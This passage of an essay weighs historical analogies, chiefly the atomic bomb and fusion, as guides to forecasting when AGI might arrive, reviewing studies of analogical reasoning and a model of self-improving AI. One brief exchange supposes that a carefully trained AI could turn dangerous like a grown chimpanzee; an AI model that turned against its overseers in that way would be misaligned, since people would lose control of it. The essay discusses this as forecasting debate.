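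AI has an equivalent in the forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote it from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate the forecast, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, also reads the essay as mainly about how people and machines would divide work. This context makes Simon's view of employment more defensible, but his claim about what machines could do was still badly wrong, whether the twenty years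 ended in 1980 or 1985.

Other early forecasts failed too. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion in a match. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, so by 2022 more than half had proved too optimistic. Some researchers became more careful. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said that AI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

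Pessimists such as Rutherford and Wilbur Wright have done no better. Sometimes optimism about one technology causes pessimism about another. In the 1960s Boeing's Joe Sutter had trouble recruiting engineers for the 747 because they expected supersonic airliners to take its passengers. Boeing made the 747 wide enough for two shipping containers side by side so that it could later be used as a freighter. It became the best-selling large jet of its time. With superconductivity, people were too pessimistic and then too optimistic within about a year. The ceramics of 1986 worked at temperatures that physicists had thought impossible, and in 1987 people expected far more from them than anyone could manufacture. Simon was too optimistic and Wright too pessimistic, so their mistakes give no more reason to believe today's sceptics than today's enthusiasts.

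### Counting the failures

Someone who ignores forecasts and looks only at what happened can still go wrong by leaving out the failures, a mistake called survivor bias. Suppose that of 20 promising technologies, eight mature within 30 years, four take longer and eight never do. A historian who studies only the 12 successes finds that two-thirds matured within 30 years, but someone at the start should have given each technology a 40 percent chance of maturing that quickly.

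The odds of maturing change with time. By the same numbers, 12 of the technologies have not matured after 30 years, and only four of those ever will. A technology that has not matured by then therefore has a one in three chance of ever maturing. A list of successes alone would not be enough to calculate this chance.

Historians also can't be sure which technologies belong among the eight failures. Fusion may look like a failure today and a slow success in 2050. If two of the eight eventually succeed, the share of successes that matured within 30 years drops from 67 percent (8 of 12) to 57 percent (8 of 14), while the share of all 20 technologies stays at 40 percent. The second measure is better but harder to calculate, because it requires a list of everything that looked promising at the start. Gross and colleagues, for example, chose only technologies that had succeeded. The four cases in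 this section have the opposite bias. They are famous for stalling, so they can't show how often promising technologies stall.

### How far AI could go before it stalls

People who expect AI to keep advancing can reply that, unlike fusion, it is already in practical use. Nearly half of employed American adults use generative AI for their jobs, whereas fusion has never supplied a paying customer with electricity. The remaining question is how far AI will advance.

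Even if AI in general keeps spreading, AGI could still fail to arrive. A technology can come into wider use while its performance stalls, as passenger aircraft did. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and more than 4 billion in 2019, yet a modern Boeing 777 cruises at 84 percent of the speed of sound, about as fast as the jets of the 1960s. AI could likewise become part of nearly every job without ever being able to do every job.

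At the end of 2026 there was little sign of such a stall, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. But rapid progress doesn't rule out a stall soon. When the airlines made their forecasts in 1967, the top speed of aircraft had risen from about 30 miles an hour to three times the speed of sound in little more than sixty years.

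## Why people argue from technological history, and the usual errors

People who want to persuade an audience about AI usually cite the bomb, electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because audiences already know how those stories ended. They rarely cite technologies that never became widespread, such as Concorde. This selection introduces survivorship bias before anyone has made an argument.

An analogy is a quick way to explain something new. Without learning how a language model works, a manager who hears that AI is like electricity will expect to find uses for it in every department and to buy it from a few large suppliers. An analogy also affects how urgent the subject seems. Calls for an AI Manhattan Project suggest an emergency, while calling AI a "normal technology" suggests that there is plenty of time.

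A vivid precedent can also help win funding. In 1976 doctors found a new strain of swine flu at an American army base, and memories of the 1918 pandemic helped persuade Congress to pay for vaccinating the whole population against a pandemic that never came. Experts' estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2% to 20%, but politicians heard mostly that one was "probable".

Finally, a precedent can make a radical policy seem more respectable. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed, but people who now propose international control of AI chips can point out that governments once seriously discussed something just as drastic.

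A historical comparison can be useful without being accurate, but a forecast needs an accurate one. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) describes the usual inference, in which two events share one feature, the earlier event also had a second, and so the later event is expected to have it too. One such argument is that famous scientists dismissed atomic energy, yet the bomb arrived 32 years after a novelist imagined it, so AGI, which famous scientists now dismiss, will also arrive quickly. This works only if the shared feature had something to do with the speed, and Rutherford's doubts did not make the bomb arrive sooner.

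### Forty-three works on AI and the bomb

Nuclear technology is probably the precedent that AI policy researchers have studied most. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it. She searched two large academic journal databases, an archive of unpublished papers and the open web, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or policy and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that barely discussed a nuclear example, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to AI weapons.

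She sorted the works by the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear material | An example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Fission to the first attempts at control | Spies got through the security at Los Alamos, so an AI company shouldn't count on a long lead in which to work on safety |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Safer AI could increase the danger if it encourages companies to release systems sooner |
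| International agreements | The IAEA and arms-control treaties | Inspectors may be able to keep track of chips more easily than software |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should have to show that risks are below a limit set in advance |

Critics often object that nuclear technology and AI are too different for such lessons to carry over. AI has many uses, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to inspect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. It supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to a world in which rival countries could sabotage each other's AI projects. It also provides warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and widens the range of policies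 people are willing to discuss. She adds that it is useful to learn when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This is a good answer to people who would ban the comparison. But someone has to know a good deal about AI to discover that nuclear inspections wouldn't work for it, so in that case the nuclear precedent raises a useful question that has to be answered with facts about AI. The review also can't show how often the analogy has helped or misled people, because it covers only authors who thought the nuclear case worth writing about.

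None of the uses of analogy that Hatz defends involves predicting when AI will mature. A diplomat can learn from the Baruch Plan without believing that AI will develop as fast as the bomb did. A forecaster can apply the bomb's timetable to AI only if the two technologies are closely similar, which Hatz's argument does not require.

### How people choose a precedent

During the First World War, Woodrow Wilson worried that disputes with Britain over shipping would lead to war, as they had under James Madison in 1812. Khong quotes his reasoning, which was that he and Madison were the only Princeton men who had become president.

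In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether such irrelevant likenesses affect people's judgements. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

He then gave 42 political science students an imaginary crisis in which a small democracy faced an aggressive neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The crisis was otherwise the same, but students who read the version that recalled the Second World War favoured stronger intervention.

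These were small experiments, and the participants faced no consequences for a bad recommendation. Still, irrelevant details swayed even the sportswriters and coaches, who judged players for a living. Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology involve many such details. J. Robert Oppenheimer spoke of the attraction of scientific discovery and later worried about what he had helped to make, and Geoffrey Hinton has said similar things about his own work on AI. The resemblance is striking but has no bearing on how soon anyone will build AGI.

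Khong studied President Lyndon Johnson's decision about whether to send another 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. When Johnson met his advisers on 21 July 1965, George Ball argued against sending them, and several colleagues attacked his case. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked whether they couldn't see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich", where Britain and France had given in to Hitler in 1938.

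Khong concluded that analogies shaped the decision itself and were not just a way for politicians to sell it afterward. He had read declassified records, counted the analogies that officials used in public and in private, and interviewed twelve of the people involved. Officials used analogies to work out what sort of problem they had, how much was at stake and what to do, and then to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it was right and what dangers it carried.

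| Precedent | What officials took from it |
|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Giving way to an aggressor leads to a larger war |
| Korea, 1950–1953 | American troops can save an ally, but invading the North may bring China into the war |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | The French lost to the same opponents in the same country |

The Korean precedent fits what Johnson did especially well, since he sent large numbers of troops to the South but did not invade the North. Khong takes the fit as evidence that the analogy influenced the choice. His comparison of public and private statements strengthens the case but can't settle it, because officials also have to persuade one another in private, as Lodge was doing.

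Khong also describes how the lesson drawn from one mistake can lead to the next. British and French leaders thought that rigid diplomacy had caused the First World War, so they were conciliatory towards Germany in the 1930s. After Munich, leaders were determined not to appease anyone. In 1956 the British prime minister Anthony Eden treated Egypt's president Nasser as another Hitler, which led to the disastrous attempt to seize the Suez Canal. Technology forecasters can overcorrect in the same way. A forecaster who remembers Herbert Simon's predictions of the 1960s may dismiss good evidence that AI is advancing, while one who remembers Rutherford may believe almost any optimistic forecast.

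### Whether analogies improve forecasts

People often stop looking once they find one precedent that suits them. When American officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, they relied on the record of Milford Haven in Wales, which seemed the most comparable port. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

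Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a more careful method would help. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, most disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. For each conflict, the experts had to choose the actual outcome from a list of three to six.

Some experts gave their opinion unaided. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted likenesses and differences, rated each case's similarity out of ten and matched its outcome to the closest one on the list of possible outcomes. The forecast was the outcome matched to the highest-rated case, even if the expert expected a different one. Unaided judgement produced 106 forecasts and the structured method produced 97. The figures in the table are averages across the eight conflicts, and some come from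 Green and Armstrong's longer 2004 version.

| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Unaided expert judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| – from experts who thought of one case | 38% |
| – from experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| – from experts who thought of two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Green, in *The Ombudsman*, compared the unaided experts' forecasts with 169 forecasts that novices made about the same conflicts. The experts did little better, so their poor result was not due to which experts happened to take part.

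Experts also tended to make poor use of their own analogies. In 22 cases, their prediction differed from the one implied by the analogy they had rated most similar. They were right in 25 percent of those cases, while following the analogy would have been right in 45 percent.

It is less clear why thinking of several cases helped. Perhaps comparing them makes people notice what matters, or perhaps people who can think of several cases are better informed. Years of experience didn't improve accuracy, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Taking the most common outcome across all the experts' cases was only 40 percent accurate, so it may be better to use a long list to find the closest match than to pool all the cases. The differences are fairly small, though, and the study covered only eight conflicts, with the 60 percent figure based on just 23 forecasts.

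The test also involved choosing from a list of outcomes, which is much easier than predicting when something will be invented. The nearest evidence on timing comes from an experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, in which 123 people estimated how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they explained how the earlier tasks related to the new one, and twice as large a share of them finished by the date they had given. This result may not carry over to forecasts of AGI, because students have done many assignments before and nobody has built AGI.

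### Two meanings of "AI is like nuclear weapons"

A well-known precedent can contain more than one analogy. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often confuse two sudden changes.

In 1945, nuclear weapons put explosive power about 7,000 years ahead of its earlier trend. By 1960, the best explosives were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight. If AI resembled nuclear weapons in this respect, some new kind of AI would suddenly be far better than the earlier trend suggested.

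The other change happens inside a single pile of uranium as people add material. Very little happens until the pile reaches its critical mass, and then the chain reaction grows by itself. Grace traces to Yudkowsky the corresponding claim that AI may contribute little to its own improvement until it reaches some level of ability. After that, each improvement would help produce the next, and progress would far outpace the people who started it.

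A reaction that spreads by itself and a sudden jump in a technology's progress can each occur without the other. A stick of dynamite does nothing until a detonator starts such a reaction, yet chemical explosives improved slowly for centuries. The first transatlantic telegraph put the speed of sending a short message about 2,000 years ahead of its previous trend, without anything like a chain reaction.

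The historical jump in explosive power happened because nuclear reactions release millions of times as much energy as chemical ones, and there is no energy source in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Critical mass also prevents anyone from starting with a tiny atomic bomb, but Grace argues that this does not explain the jump. Fission was discovered less than seven years before the first bomb exploded, so even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily more powerful over those years, explosives would have advanced by about a thousand years' worth of ordinary progress every year.

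The two claims therefore need different evidence. Supporting a sudden jump requires finding a new method whose effect was much larger than that of any earlier one, with few intermediate steps available. Supporting a chain reaction requires showing that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

A simple model shows why that threshold matters. People improve an AI system by 1 percent, the improved system finds a further gain of *r* percent, that gain leads to another of *r*² percent, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *r*) percent, which is 2 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 10 percent when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic is evidence that *r* is above zero, but doesn't show that it has reached 1. The finding also has little to do with whether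 AI will make a jump like that of explosives in 1945.

A chain reaction can also pass the threshold without exploding. After the Chicago pile became critical, its power grew slowly enough for people to control it by hand, because a few of its neutrons emerged late. The speed of a chain reaction depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes. If every improvement in AI needed a new three-month training run, progress could speed up by itself and still leave people time to react.

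A third nuclear analogy is about speed: nuclear technology took 32 years to mature, from 1913 to 1945. The analogies to the jump in explosive power and to critical mass don't support this one. Explosives could have made the same jump after a century of research, and uranium's critical mass would have been the same however long the research took.

### Should people give up analogies?

The researcher Matthew Barnett collected ten comparisons that well-known people had used for AI, including an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Barnett argued that most of them do more harm than good, complaining that such images lead people to mistake a picture for a model of how future AI will behave.

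Barnett also thinks people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. In a podcast interview, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but can tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows a carefully raised AI could turn out to be dangerous, but denies that it shows this is likely.

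Barnett still allows analogies to explain an idea. He also allows them as members of a reference class if the forecaster looks for all the relevant cases and doesn't keep only the convenient ones.

One objection was that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species. Barnett answered that developers train AI systems to behave well, which is more like breeding dogs than taking a wild animal home. By then the two sides were discussing how training works, so the analogy had at least helped them find what they disagreed about.

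In his reply to Barnett, David Manheim doubted that there was a better alternative. Nobody has a working theory of how future AI will think, and Barnett's own forecast rested on what he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim objected that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, and that it hides the choice of which trend to extend and what shape to give it. The factory motors at the start of this history illustrate his point, since a sceptic and an enthusiast could extrapolate from the same year-9 count and both be badly wrong.

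Barnett has the stronger argument about timing. We now have direct measurements of how many people use AI, how much time it saves them and how quickly it improves, and these are better evidence than analogies with uranium or dynamos. Manheim is right that the measurements still need interpretation. As a compromise, another reader, Chris Leong, suggested offering a second plausible analogy alongside the first and explaining where AI lies between them.

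The table lists seven popular comparisons, with one way each fits AI and one way it doesn't.

| AI is like... | A likeness | A difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | Its reasoning may be very unlike ours | It learned from human writing |
| The brain | Larger networks tend to be more capable | Brains took over a million years to double in size |
| Climate change | Controlling it may need worldwide cooperation | The climate changes over decades |
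| Electricity | Many industries buy it from a few suppliers | It needs no new network of wires to reach customers |
| The Industrial Revolution | Owners may gain before workers do | It affects offices more than factories |
| The neocortex, the brain's outer layer | It could help people plan and predict | Companies own it |
| Nuclear fission | Governments could control scarce materials or equipment | Private companies developed it first |

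The best historical analogy for AI depends on the question, and an analogy that works well for one question isn't necessarily more reliable for another. Electricity is a fair guide to how companies might sell AI, but a poor guide to AI's effect on unemployment, because electric motors in factories mostly replaced steam engines, not workers. The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for job losses.

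### Checking an analogy

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt spent years studying how American governments misuse history. According to Open Forum's *History rhymes*, they believed that policymakers will use analogies regardless of advice, so the practical aim is to help them use analogies better. May and Neustadt's 1986 book *Thinking in Time* offers about a dozen short exercises for this.

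*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main steps officials can take when reasoning from precedent. Before discussing what to do, they write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are assuming. When somebody mentions a precedent, they list at least three similarities to the present case and at least three differences. They also trace the story back as far as they reasonably can and assign probabilities to what they expect to happen.

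The last exercise comes from the swine flu affair. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked his fellow advisers what new evidence would change their minds about vaccinating everyone. Nobody pursued the question, and Neustadt and May recommend that officials always ask it.

Neustadt and May's best example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy's advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and took the comparison seriously after examining it. They dropped less helpful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of a strike. However, Neustadt and May picked this single case knowing that it had ended well, and Kennedy's team had never heard of their exercises. Green and Armstrong's experiment is better evidence that listing and comparing precedents helps.

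Two further rules seem worth adding for forecasts about technology. Forecasters should decide how to choose the start and end dates before they calculate anything, and they should include a case that supports the opposite conclusion. They can then apply the whole procedure to the claim that AGI could arrive within about three decades because the atomic bomb did.

The first step is to separate what is known from what is presumed, which includes checking the history. For example, the historian Mark Walker, working from German records, found that the German army chose heavy water over graphite for its reactors mainly because of cost. A German physicist had realised that impurities had spoiled the country's graphite tests, and had told the army how to make graphite pure enough. Yet people who want AI companies to keep their research secret often say that the Germans chose heavy water by mistake,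 because Szilard's campaign for secrecy hid Fermi's graphite measurements from them. The dates of the bomb are well established, but it is a presumption that AI is now, or was at some earlier point, where nuclear physics was in 1913.

The likenesses and differences come next.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Leading scientists disagreed about whether it was possible | The bomb had one buyer, and AI has many |
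| Spending rose very quickly once people believed in it | Everyone could see that the bomb worked, but there is no agreed test for AGI |
| Developers feared that a rival would get there first | AI was in daily use before anyone had built AGI, while nobody used nuclear energy before the first reactor |

Spending and rivalry sped up the development of nuclear technology, but only after the discovery of fission in December 1938. The scientists' disagreement did not speed it up. So the similarities that could affect the pace all belong to the last six or seven years of the period, and nothing in the left-hand column supports using the other 25 years as an analogy for AI.

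One possible rule for choosing dates is to count from the first scientific proposal of a mechanism to the first working device. The bomb took 12 years from Szilard's idea. The first mathematical model of an artificial neuron appeared in 1943, so the same interval would put AGI in 1955, a year before AI became a field of research. Someone who wrote the rule down before applying it would have to admit that it fails, rather than move AI's starting point to a later year.

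Fusion power is a good comparison with the bomb because it came from the same branch of physics and many of the same governments paid for it. After more than seventy years of work, it has still not supplied a paying customer. One reason for the difference is that a bomb has to work once, for about a millionth of a second, whereas a power station has to run reliably for years at a price people will pay. An AI that could replace most workers would have to meet the power station's standard. But unlike fusion power, AI is already useful and earns money, so neither precedent is clearly the better guide.

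Alexander's remaining question is what evidence would change the forecaster's mind. In October 2026, about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed work from a person. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could agree now to lower the odds if more than half of the changes there still need a person at the end of 2028. Someone who expects AGI to take generations could agree to raise the odds if fewer than a tenth do.
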